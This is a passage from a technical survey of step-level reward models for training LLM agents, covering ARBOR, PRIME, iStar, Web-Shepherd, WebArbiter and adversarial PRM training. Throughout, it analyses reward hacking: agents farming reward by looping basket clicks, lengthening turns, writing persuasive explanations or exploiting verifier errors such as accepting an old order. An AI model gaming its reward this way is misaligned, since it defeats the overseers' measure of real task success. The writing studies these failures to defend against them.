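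*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates criteria for the search process itself. For each question, a language model compares the agent's best attempt with its worst and with the runner-up, then drafts criteria for good searching. A draft is kept only if it separates the attempts and its scores correlate with answer accuracy. The model later merges the kept drafts into general criteria, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient. At each update, a judge compares attempts on two of these criteria.

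*ARBOR* averaged 61.1% accuracy on four question sets with an 8-billion-parameter agent, compared with 56.9% for GRPO with outcome rewards. Accuracy was 2.6 points lower when the trainer discarded each criterion after one use, so the agent benefited from keeping criteria as well as renewing them.

*ARBOR* drops a criterion if its correlation with answer accuracy falls too low. This directly tests for exploitation, because a trick that satisfies the criterion without improving the answers weakens the correlation. But the correlation covers the criterion's whole history, so *ARBOR* is slow to drop a criterion with a long good record. And when every answer to a question is wrong, accuracy can't distinguish an honest search from a trick, even though the agent depends most on the judge in those cases.

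Both methods also drop criteria that no longer distinguish between the agent's attempts. This saves computation, but it can remove the penalty for a trick once the agent has stopped using it, and the agent may then start using it again. Keeping penalties for known tricks permanently would be safer.

### How often to retrain and what to keep

*ARBOR* provides some evidence on how often to update. Merging the drafts whenever 4, 8 or 16 had accumulated beat outcome rewards alone, and 8 worked best. Performance dropped when the trainer waited for 32, because by then the criteria described an earlier policy. Updating too early is also a problem, since a few drafts are weak evidence for a general rule. *rePIRL* updates its scorer on every batch, but with a learning rate about 17 times lower than the policy's, so each update changes little.

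Retraining the reward model works better before the agent's success collapses than after. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small chat models and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had exploited an early reward model did not recover, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Choudhury continued from the previous policy without this problem, probably because the policy's success had levelled off but not yet fallen. Restarting an agent would mean teaching it the same skills again, so returning to the best checkpoint before retraining is a reasonable compromise.

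Wolf and colleagues also tested which labels the scorer should learn from. Training it on the labels from every round worked best. Training it on a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data, was only slightly better than using the latest labels alone, so most of the benefit of keeping old labels seems to have come from having more data. Gains faded after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

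Agent trainers can't copy this directly, because the chat labels were preferences between two answers, which stay true as the policy changes, whereas a step's success rate changes with the policy. In the shopping example, mixing equal numbers of old and new rollouts would give the basket click a score of 0.475, more than twice its current value of 0.20. A trainer can keep old examples of pointless loops, which are pointless under any policy, but should estimate the value of ordinary steps from recent rollouts.

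Another option is to reweight old data towards what the current policy is likely to do. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* found that retraining with this reweighting every few updates was enough to improve summarisation and chat. Over long rollouts, though, the weights become extreme. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 steps, the rollout's weight is more than 600 million. Reweighting also can't teach the reward model about a trick that never occurs in the old data.

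### What the rollouts cost on live websites

At about 15 actions per game, 10,000 rollouts of ALFWorld take 150,000 actions, and 70,000 rollouts take about a million. A text game can run these quickly. On a live website where each action takes three seconds, 150,000 actions would occupy 50 browsers for two and a half hours, and a million would take about 17 hours. Tasks of 50 steps would take more than three times as long. The trainer has to repeat the rollouts in every round, and a real shop is unlikely to accept 10,000 test orders.

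Labelling steps by returning to an intermediate state and continuing from there costs even more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the search fees for this prohibitive, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* says labelling costs are a particular problem when the reward model must be updated often. PRIME and iStar, a related method for agents, avoid step labels by updating the reward model from outcomes alone.

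The easiest data to collect are the rollouts that the agent's own training already produces. *RLAnything* uses 96 of them per update on OSWorld to train both the agent and the judge, so retraining the judge requires no extra interaction with the environment. It does require more computation, because the judge can produce up to 8,640 votes per update, with three votes per step and up to 30 steps per rollout. Batches this small also usually miss rare tricks. A trick that occurs in one rollout in a thousand would appear in only about 9% of them, while 10,000 rollouts would contain about ten examples.

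The number of successes matters as well as the number of rollouts. In AgentPRM, the agent improved within the first 150 updates of the second round, but later in the first. Choudhury suggests that the second PRM gave better guidance because it had learned from more successful rollouts. His starting policy won 64.9% of its games. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would provide only 100 successes in 10,000 rollouts, and if an agent never succeeded, every step would have a value of zero.

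### Why retraining can't correct a faulty verifier

A retrained PRM learns the mistakes of the program or judge that decides which rollouts succeeded. For example, the verifier accepts an old pillow order as a new one 30% of the time, while honest attempts have only an 18% chance of acceptance. After retraining, the PRM will score opening the old order at about 0.30 and an honest first search at about 0.18. The PRM then rewards the trick from its first step, whereas the verifier rewarded it only at the end of a rollout. More rollouts would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't correct either.

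Errors that don't depend on the agent's behaviour do less damage. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of all successes and 10% of all failures, whatever the agent did. A step with a true success rate of p then gets an average label of

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

This compresses the differences between steps but keeps the steps in the right order. Tricks like the old order do not, so before each round of retraining, people should check accepted rollouts and correct the verifier whose verdicts will train the PRM.

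## Can step rewards be derived from outcomes alone and updated during training?

Retraining a PRM takes a lot of work, largely because it requires new labels for individual steps. An implicit process reward avoids this by training a language model to predict whether a whole rollout succeeded, using a formula that splits into one score per step. The trainer can then update the scorer after every batch with the same outcome labels that train the agent. Agents trained this way have done better than agents trained on outcome rewards alone. However, the step scores can be poor even when the predictions for whole rollouts are good, and an agent can still earn reward by repeating an action.

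### From a probability ratio to a step reward

The idea comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*. The trainer starts with two copies of one language model. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed, while the scorer, π_φ, learns. The score of a whole rollout is

r(rollout) = β · log(π_φ(rollout) / π_ref(rollout))

β is only a scale factor, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. A sigmoid turns r into a predicted chance of success, and training adjusts the scorer until its predictions fit the verifier's labels. This raises the probability that the scorer assigns to successful rollouts and lowers it for failed ones.

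A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The score of the rollout is therefore the sum of one term per step:

reward for step t = β · log(π_φ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t))

For an agent, a_t is everything it writes in that turn and does not include the web pages it gets back.

Suppose the shopping agent takes two steps. It searches for the right pillows, then orders them in the wrong size.

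| Step | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, scorer | Difference | Reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −60 | −40 | +20 | +1.0 |
| Order | −50 | −80 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Whole rollout | −110 | −120 | −10 | −0.5 |

The sigmoid of −0.5 is 0.38, so the scorer predicts a 38% chance of success. The search gets a reward of 1.0 and the order gets −1.5, although nobody labelled either step.

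### What the step scores measure

Yuan and colleagues prove a formula for the running total of these rewards after any step:

running total = β · log(average of exp(r/β))

The average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the rollout. The result is called a Q-value, but with a small β it differs greatly from an ordinary average because the exponential gives most of the weight to the best endings. If a scorer gives complete rollouts 1 for success and 0 for failure, apart from a constant that cancels between steps, a state from which half the endings succeed is worth 0.97, and one from which 1% succeed is worth 0.77. A step from the worse state to the better one earns only 0.20, and a step that then ruins the task loses 0.97. With ordinary averages, those two steps would earn 0.49 and lose 0.50.

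The formula makes the step scores consistent with the scorer's overall score for the rollout, but that overall score can still be inaccurate. The proof uses only the fact that a language model's probabilities add up to 1, so it holds for any two models, even untrained ones.

The scorer worked well at choosing among finished answers. Yuan and colleagues trained scorers on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers from three other models. The best scorer's picks were right 50.4% of the time on average. A PRM trained on rollout labels for the same problems reached 47.8%. The implicit scorer that needed the least computation reached 48.4%, while collecting the PRM's data and training it took about 39 times as much computation. Adding step labels to the implicit scorer did not improve it further. None of these experiments trained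 a policy against the scores, so they did not test exploitation.

### Updating the scorer on every batch

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought the method into reinforcement learning under the name PRIME. The policy, the scorer and the reference model all begin as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every step reward is zero at first. Each update then has five stages:

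1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a verifier marks them right or wrong.
2. A filter selects problems according to how often the policy solved them.
3. The scorer and the reference model together give a reward to every token.
4. The scorer trains on the verdicts for these same solutions.
5. The policy trains on the outcome rewards plus the token rewards.

The trainer calculates a separate return from each kind of reward, then adds the returns. The next table shows average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics and programming after 240 updates of a 7-billion-parameter model. The four algorithms differ mainly in their baseline. RLOO, for example, compares each solution with the average of the others in its group.

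| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |

With RLOO, PRIME needed 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward. Each update took about 28% longer, but the run took about half the time. PRIME saved much more time compared with a method that estimates step values by continuing from intermediate points. On a small model, 96 updates took that method 13.9 hours and PRIME 1.2 hours, with similar accuracy.

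Cui and colleagues also trained a scorer in advance on 500,000 extra examples, then compared a run that kept it frozen with one that applied PRIME's updates. To measure the scorer's accuracy, they paired right and wrong solutions from the policy and checked whether the scorer rated the right one higher. The frozen scorer started out accurate but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while the updated one improved and its policy earned more outcome reward. The most accurate scorer had no advance training and learned only from the policy's own solutions. Cui and colleagues suggest that it suffered less from distribution shift because it started as a copy of the policy.

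The PRIME paper describes the frozen scorer's decline as over-optimisation. Its accuracy curve does show that a frozen scorer becomes less useful, but distribution shift alone could explain that, so the curve can't show whether the policy exploited the scorer. The runs with an updated scorer are more reassuring, because PRIME kept improving for 800 updates without collapsing.

Another PRIME experiment shows how much performance is lost when the scores are used in a completely safe way. The trainer can subtract the scorer's running total from the outcome as a baseline instead of using it as a reward. A baseline depends only on what came before the current token, so it can't change which policy is best, however wrong the scorer is. In the PPO setting, this version averaged 36.6%, compared with 39.4% when the scores were rewards and 35.8% for ordinary PPO. Most of PRIME's gain therefore came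 from using the scores as rewards, which also allows the policy to exploit them.

### Rewarding an agent's whole turns

*Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents. This version, first called OPRL and later iStar, gives one reward per turn, covering both the agent's reasoning and its action. Its reference model is the latest copy of the policy.

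The scorer learns from pairs. After the policy attempts a task eight times, the trainer matches a successful rollout with a failed one and minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(r(success) − r(failure))

The loss falls as the scorer rates the success further above the failure. Because it uses pairs, the method can also work where no program can check the result, since a judge only has to pick the better rollout.

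Each step then receives the sum of two advantages:

A(step) = A_outcome(rollout) + A_step(step)

In iStar, the outcome part compares the rollout with the others in its group. The step part takes the step's implicit reward, subtracts the mean reward over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Unlike PRIME, iStar doesn't add up the rewards of later steps, so the step part gives an early action no credit for making higher step rewards possible later.

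Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. They compared several versions in single runs with 7-billion-parameter models.

| Reward in training | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (RLOO) | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome and the puzzle's own step rewards | not applicable | 87.5% |
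| Implicit rewards added to the outcome before normalising | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Implicit rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The methods rank in the same order on both tasks, but the size of iStar's gain is uncertain. Its average success rates, 86.5% and 91.7%, were slightly lower than in these runs. Liu and colleagues also report elsewhere a gain over RLOO of 6.3 points on each task, which doesn't match the table. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, iStar reached 80.5%, PRIME 74.2% and RLOO 71.9%. PRIME improved about as fast as iStar early in training on WebShop, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its token-level rewards, which become noisier as rollouts get longer.

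They explain the weak result for the version that adds the rewards first by arguing that a trainer should gate step credit by final success. But adding two advantages doesn't gate step credit. If half of the eight rollouts succeed, each failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −1. A step in a failed rollout with a step advantage of +1.5 still has a total advantage of +0.5, so the update makes that step more likely. Normalising the two parts separately probably helps more by keeping either from dominating merely because its numbers are larger.

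In SOTOPIA, the hardest of the three environments to score, agents play characters with private goals, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and 48% that Liu and colleagues report. The smaller gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, while the larger is well above it.

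*AgentRM* (2025) also trained an implicit reward model for agents, alongside an explicit one and an LLM judge, but used them to choose among an agent's attempts rather than to train the agent.

### Can a repeated action still earn?

The scorer and the reference model assign new probabilities each time the agent repeats an action, so each repetition has its own reward. Suppose the scorer has learned that rollouts with basket clicks usually succeed. It gives the click a probability of 10%, while the reference model gives it 5%, and both give the same probability to removing the pillows. Each loop then earns 0.05 × log(10%/5%), or about 0.035, and thirty loops earn slightly more than 1, the reward for a correct order.

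Cui and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both describe their rewards as potential-based shaping, but that does not rule out this kind of exploit. In PRIME, the potential is the running total of the step rewards. Any series of rewards is the change in its own running total, so having this form does not by itself prevent exploitation. The classical guarantee also requires the potential to be zero where the rollout stops. Here the final potential is the scorer's score for the whole rollout, which the thirty loops have raised by 1. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes a scorer that fits the verifier's preferences perfectly, which leaves no errors for an agent to exploit.

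Raw implicit rewards do have a limit that other learned rewards lack. For any policy π, the definitions above give

average total reward = β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_φ)]

Neither divergence can be negative, so the average can't exceed β times the policy's distance from the reference model. With β = 0.05, a policy must move at least 20 nats away to get an average of 1. A KL penalty of 0.05 per nat against the same reference would keep the policy from gaining anything from step rewards alone. This penalty is mild, since even 0.10 per nat allowed nearly full success in the earlier example.

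If the reference is the current policy, as in iStar, the distance between them is zero and the average total reward is zero or less. An agent then can't expect to gain reward from extra steps in general, though particular actions can still score above average. But iStar subtracts the mean from the step rewards, divides the result by their standard deviation and uses no KL penalty. A basket click that scores above the group's mean therefore gets a positive advantage, however small its raw reward, and the limit on the average total no longer applies.

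The scorer's updates provide the main defence. If the agent loops thirty times and fails, the next update lowers the probability of that rollout under the scorer, and the loops lose some of their reward. But if the agent loops thirty times and then succeeds by buying the right pillows, the update raises the probability of the whole rollout, including the loops. The scorer learns to penalise a useless action only if that action is more common in failures than in successes. Like a retrained PRM, it also learns the verifier's mistakes.

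iStar is also weak when every rollout in a group fails. It can't form a pair from such a group, so thescorer gets no training signal. The outcome advantages are all zero as well, so the policy's update depends only on the step rewards. Normalising gives these rewards full strength even if the scorer rates every step nearly the same.

An agent could also increase its reward by writing longer turns. A turn's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, so if the scorer slightly favours a certain style of reasoning, the agent gets more reward by writing more of it. Liu and colleagues limited this on WebShop by capping turns at 512 tokens.

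Liu and colleagues' training curves show no sign of farming. On both WebShop and VisualSokoban, the agent took fewer steps per rollout as its success increased, and the step rewards rose before the outcome reward did, rather than rising while it fell. But those runs lasted 200 updates, and Choudhury's household agent, trained against a fixed PRM, began to decline only after 400. The ablations don't include a frozen scorer, so they don't show how much updating the scorer protected against farming.

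Training on implicit rewards alone could also make the policy worse. Liu and colleagues prove that when the current policy is the reference, maximising the step rewards moves the policy towards the scorer's own behaviour. Yuan and colleagues had found that their starting model solved 45.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but only 25.8% after they trained it into their best scorer. A good judge of solutions can therefore be a poor policy to imitate. Their scorers were trained on a fixed set of solutions, so a scorer updated during training may behave better.

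### Why good predictions can hide bad step scores

In the two-step example, training constrains only the total of −0.5. The scorer could have given the sensible search −1.5 and the wrong order +1.0, with the same prediction and loss. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* identifies this as the central weakness of the method. The trainer uses the individual step scores even though it fitted only their sum, so those scores may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

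Many varied rollouts narrow the range of possible step scores. If other rollouts contain the same search followed by a correct order, the scorer can't give the search a low score without also predicting failure for those rollouts. But an agent's steps are long and rarely repeat word for word, so many different step scores may still fit the data.

The paper tested the step scores on ProcessBench, the error-finding test that the Qwen team used. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, an ordinary implicit scorer reached an F1 of 25.4, while an explicit scorer trained to rate single tokens reached 38.2. The gap was much smaller when the scorers chose among whole solutions, at 25.1% against 27.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the ProcessBench gap narrowed to 42.2 against 45.3. ProcessBench solutions have a different format from the scorers' training data, whereas the whole solutions had the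 same format. The low ProcessBench scores could therefore come from the unfamiliar format as well as from the freedom to divide the total in the wrong way.

The paper's remedy is to train the scorer at every point in the rollout instead of only at the end. For the first t tokens, it calculates the average log-ratio

v(t) = (β/t) · (sum of log(π_φ/π_ref) over the first t tokens)

and trains v(t) to predict the final outcome. Using the average prevents the score from growing simply because the text is longer. In the pillow example, the scorer would now have to make a prediction after the search as well as after the order. If most rollouts that begin with that search succeed, a score of −1.5 would produce a large loss. The reward for a token is still the change in the unaveraged running total.

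This raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 25.4 to 39.1 for the smallest model and from 42.2 to 45.6 for the largest. The method still needs only outcome labels. The table shows the policies' average accuracy on five mathematics tests after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | GRPO, outcomes only | PRIME | GRPO with the new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
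| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

PRIME beat outcome rewards by less than a point on the two Qwen models and did worse than them on the two Llama models, whereas its advantage in Cui and colleagues' own experiments was 1.7 to 4.1 points. The new scorer beat outcome rewards on all four models, though only negligibly on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Also updating the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy didn't choose raised scores by up to another 1.4 points, and the scorer can rate those tokens without new rollouts.

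Even the improved scorer gives little information about single tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* took 2,500 possible next tokens at random points in solutions and completed the solution once from each. The running score predicted success modestly, ranking a random successful branch above a random failed one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The change in score from the token itself had almost no correlation with success (0.02). A weak correlation is expected because one token rarely decides a solution. An agent's turn contains many tokens, but the paper tests only mathematics, so it remains unclear how well the improved scorer would score whole turns.

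### When updating makes the scorer worse

In the same paper, updating the scorer on every batch without further precautions soon reduced its accuracy almost to chance on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen scorer. The paper attributes this to an imbalance between failed and successful solutions. On hard problems, nearly every solution fails, so the scorer can reduce its loss by predicting failure without learning what distinguishes the rare success.

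The correction has two parts. The scorer's prediction starts from the problem's success rate, so it only has to learn what makes one solution better than another. The trainer then weights each solution by how unusual its outcome was. If μ is the share of solutions that succeeded, each success gets a weight of 1 − μ and each failure a weight of μ. With one success in eight, the success counts 0.875 and the seven failures count 0.125 each, also a total of 0.875. Either part alone stabilised training, but the two together worked best. On the smallest Qwen model, they raised the policy's accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

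This may explain why PRIME's updates helped in Cui and colleagues' experiments. Their filter selects problems by success rate, which can remove those the model almost always solves or almost always fails. iStar's pairs are balanced automatically, since each contains one success and one failure. A trainer who updates an implicit scorer on a hard agent task should use pairs or weights like these, because early batches will consist mostly of failures. Weighting doesn't help with tasks that the agent always fails, because every failure then has zero weight.

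### The process reward already inside GRPO

A trainer can also get some step-level credit from outcomes without a scorer. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that rollouts in a group often begin with the same text. A shared opening therefore receives the advantages of all the rollouts that contain it, which has the same effect as a process reward equal to the average outcome of those rollouts.

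In the earlier group of eight pillow orders with two successes, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If four attempts, including both successes, begin with the same search, that search receives two advantages of +1.73 and two of −0.58, which average +0.58. Half of the attempts that used the search succeeded. Giving it a process reward of 0.5, then subtracting the group's mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43, produces the same +0.58. GRPO has in effect estimated the step's value from repeated rollouts, as a trainer does when labelling data for a PRM.

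No learned scorer is involved, so the agent can exploit this reward only by exploiting the verifier. It also means that DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards, had some step-level credit. The paper finds that shared openings are very common in practice.

The hidden reward is available only until the rollouts diverge. After that, each step belongs to one rollout and receives that rollout's outcome. Agents also write their reasoning before each action, so two rollouts that click the same link have seldom used the same words beforehand. GiGPO recovers some of the lost comparisons by comparing steps taken from the same state. On WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that GiGPO reached 72.7%, less than one percentage point above ordinary RLOO and nearly eight points below iStar.

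## Can a step reward model be trained to resist exploitation beforehand?

A retrained scorer can learn to reject a trick only after the agent has started using it. Developers can also prepare the scorer in advance by training it on hard negatives, which are bad steps that look good. Scorers trained this way are much better than general models at choosing actions for web agents. The two leading web scorers have not been tested as training rewards, so the closest evidence on exploitation comes from mathematics and chat.

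### Why easy bad steps teach a scorer little

Many scorers learn from pairs of steps, one good and one bad, from the same state. They can use iStar's loss, with the single-step scores r(good) and r(bad) in place of scores for whole rollouts.

The correction from each pair is proportional to sigmoid(r(bad) − r(good)), which shrinks as the scorer rates the good step further above the bad one. Suppose the good step opens the page for the right pillows. If the bad step opens the shop's careers page and already scores 4 points lower, the factor is 0.018. If the bad step opens the page for 20-inch pillows and scores only 0.2 points lower, the factor is 0.45, so this pair changes the scorer about 25 times as much.

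Easy pairs also let the scorer rely on the wrong feature. If every bad step in the data leads away from pillows, the scorer can get all the pairs right by checking whether a step concerns pillows. An agent could then get high scores by opening one pillow page after another, or by writing confidently about pillows without buying any.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a related weakness in public PRMs for mathematics. Rewording a solution rightly had little effect on its score. But one PRM often still gave a high score when the solution belonged to a different question, and another penalized invented assumptions only slightly.

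They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only a PRM's scores as the reward. With one PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of that gain came from style. With the other PRM, the policy learned to write only a generic opening sentence, which had no errors but didn't solve the problem. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, which may explain why accuracy didn't rise, but the PRMs still shouldn't have scored failed solutions so highly.

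### Where hard negatives for agents come from

One source of rejected actions for training is other models. For the training data behind *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025), people completed 851 tasks on real websites. At each step, several language models proposed alternatives to the person's action, and rules removed proposals that might also work. For example, typing directly into a search box is as good as clicking on it first. This left 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 expert ones.

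The rejected actions contain a larger share of clicks and a smaller share of scrolls than the expert ones. A scorer could therefore learn to favour scrolling, which an agent can keep doing until it runs out of turns. Giving both groups the same mix of action types would remove this shortcut.

A correct action can also become a hard negative if it comes at the wrong time, such as placing an order before choosing a size. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a file-copying tool that works only within the current directory. The good action moves to the right directory first, and the bad one tries to copy the files immediately. A trainer can create such pairs by moving a later action from a successful rollout to an earlier step, but should check that the action fails there, because some steps work in either order.

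Keeping the action and changing the instruction takes even less work. If the customer now wants 20-inch pillows, a click on the 28-inch ones becomes wrong. Tiwari and colleagues use the same idea in their tests, where they change the numbers in a question but leave the solution unchanged.

The trainer can teach a step scorer to notice when an agent ignores a tool result by changing the result and keeping the agent's next step. For example, if the changed product page shows the pillows as sold out, adding them to the basket no longer makes sense. *Proof-of-Use* replaced evidence in a similar way, but used it to reward the agent directly rather than to train a step scorer.

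The most direct source of training examples is failed rollouts that scored well, because they show which mistakes the scorer already rewards. A trainer can rank failures by their process reward and label the highest first. Li and colleagues show how to label failures, though they don't rank them by score. A language model reads a failed rollout alongside a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and proposes a correction. Three other models then vote on whether the correction is better. People agreed with 96 of 100 sampled examples that passed this check. Marking only the first wrong step avoids the problem in *rePIRL*, where treating whole failed attempts as bad also lowered the scores of correct work.

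Training on artificial errors improves scorers less reliably. Li and colleagues inserted wrong actions into correct rollouts and trained two scorers on them. Accuracy rose by more than 22% in relative terms on one set of tool tasks, but on another set it barely rose for one scorer and fell slightly for the other.

### Checklists in Web-Shepherd

Web-Shepherd first turns the customer's instruction into a checklist of subgoals. For the pillow order, these might be to search, open a matching product, fill the basket and place the order. After reading the page and the proposed action, it writes a short assessment and judges each item as done, in progress or not done. Its score is

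score = average over items of [P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

If it is certain that the first two items are done, the third is in progress and the fourth is not done, the score is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. This score measures progress, so a trainer should reward changes in it instead of adding it up at every step.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the scorer ranked an expert's action above four rejected ones. The 8-billion-parameter scorer did so on 80% to 86% of steps in three groups of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. GPT-4o, using the same checklists, did so on 47% to 52% of steps.

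The scorer also guided an agent on WebArena-Lite. At each step, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions, and the agent took the one with the highest score. The success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.5%. With GPT-4o proposing the actions, it rose from 31.5% to 39.4%.

In these experiments, Kim and colleagues only chose among proposed actions, leaving reinforcement learning to future work because of the computation it needs. They suggest that choosing among proposals can reveal exploitation without reinforcement learning, but it is a much weaker test. Picking one of five proposals can make any action at most five times as likely, so a trick that the policy tries once in 10,000 steps would occur at most once in 2,000. Reinforcement learning can make the same trick common.

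### Principles in WebArbiter

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticise checklists as brittle. Websites often offer several routes to the same result, and a checklist can favour the usual one or accept an action that only looks right. WebArbiter instead summarises the page, writes criteria that suit the task, compares two proposed actions by those criteria and picks one.

It learned from about 30,000 of Web-Shepherd's pairs. On 10,000 of them, it learned to imitate explanations written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On the rest, it trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for picking the expert's action and −1 otherwise.

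The table shows how often each scorer ranked the correct action above all four rejected ones in WebPRMBench, a set of 1,150 steps that the same researchers built. The training pairs came from Mind2Web. The second row is an ablation in which the model skipped the imitation stage and wasn't asked to write criteria.

| Scorer | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
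| Untrained 7B model | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 37.9% |
| WebArbiter, 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% |

Reinforcement learning on hard negatives more than doubled the untrained model's accuracy on Mind2Web but reduced it on WebArena and AssistantBench. The model had evidently learned something about the training data that didn't hold elsewhere. A policy's behaviour changes as it trains, so a reward model with this weakness could fail even on the websites it was trained on.

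Web-Shepherd's accuracy on WebArena also differed greatly between two tests. Kim and colleagues measured 95.7% on 69 steps. Accuracy was 43.9% on WebPRMBench's 201 WebArena steps, where the rejected actions came from a wider range of models. Poor checklists don't explain the gap, because Web-Shepherd still reached 94.2% in the earlier test when it wrote its own checklists.

WebArbiter was also better at guiding agents on WebArena-Lite. Averaged over five types of website, agents using GPT-4o-mini succeeded 40.5% of the time with WebArbiter and 34.3% with Web-Shepherd. With GPT-4o, the figures were 47.0% and 40.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because Web-Shepherd's figures come from its own paper and the percentages imply that WebArbiter's runs covered 155 tasks instead of 165. WebArbiter would still lead overall if it had failed the other ten. On content-management tasks, which follow standard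 patterns, Web-Shepherd's checklists did slightly better with GPT-4o-mini and equally well with GPT-4o.

WebArbiter hasn't been tested as a training reward either, and Zhang and colleagues call that an important open direction. It would need some adaptation because it compares two actions instead of scoring each one alone. A trainer could sample several actions in each state and reward each for the share of comparisons it wins. WebArbiter also reads the agent's explanation of each action, so a policy might learn to write more persuasive explanations for the same clicks. Hiding the explanations would prevent this but could make the comparisons less accurate.

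### Scorers for tool use

Skill at judging mathematics or web pages doesn't carry over to other tools. ToolPRMBench contains 984 choices between a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one, so random guessing would score about 50%. Web-Shepherd, a scorer for web pages, averaged 49.2%, and three scorers for mathematics averaged between 50.8% and 52.8%.

Li and colleagues also trained their own scorers, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model. They used parts of two of the benchmark's four task sets, BFCL and ToolSandbox, for training. The other two, GTA and ToolTalk, therefore test whether the scorers can judge unfamiliar tools.

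| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Trained to give the answer only | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% |
| Trained to reason first | 55.1% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Trained to reason, with reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% |

The first two training methods made the scorer worse on both unfamiliar sets. The scorer also trained with reinforcement learning beat the untrained model on all four sets, though it did worse on ToolSandbox than the other two trained scorers. Its average of 78.6% was the highest of any model tested, but that lead depends on BFCL, and the general model was still clearly better on the unfamiliar tools. The reinforcement learning here trained the scorer, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen to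 an agent trained against it.

Li and colleagues used scorers to choose among eight samples on GTA and BFCL. More accurate scorers helped agents more, while scorers below 50% accuracy often made agents worse. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides another test for scorers, using human judgments of how effective each step was in complete tool-using rollouts.

### Training a model to fool the scorer

A fixed set of hard negatives gets easier as the scorer learns. Adversarial training keeps producing new ones by training a second model, the adversary, to find steps that the scorer wrongly accepts. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, do this for mathematics:

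1. The adversary takes a correct step from a reference solution and tries to introduce an error.
2. A program compares the new step with the reference solution to decide whether it is really wrong.
3. The scorer judges the step without seeing that decision.
4. The adversary and the scorer take turns to learn from the results.

The scorer gets +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for a wrong one. The adversary gets +1 if its step is wrong and the scorer accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the scorer rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Without that last penalty, the adversary would lose nothing by leaving steps correct. Half of the scorer's examples are correct steps, which discourages it from rejecting everything. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the adversary, so that the scorer can still detect old errors.

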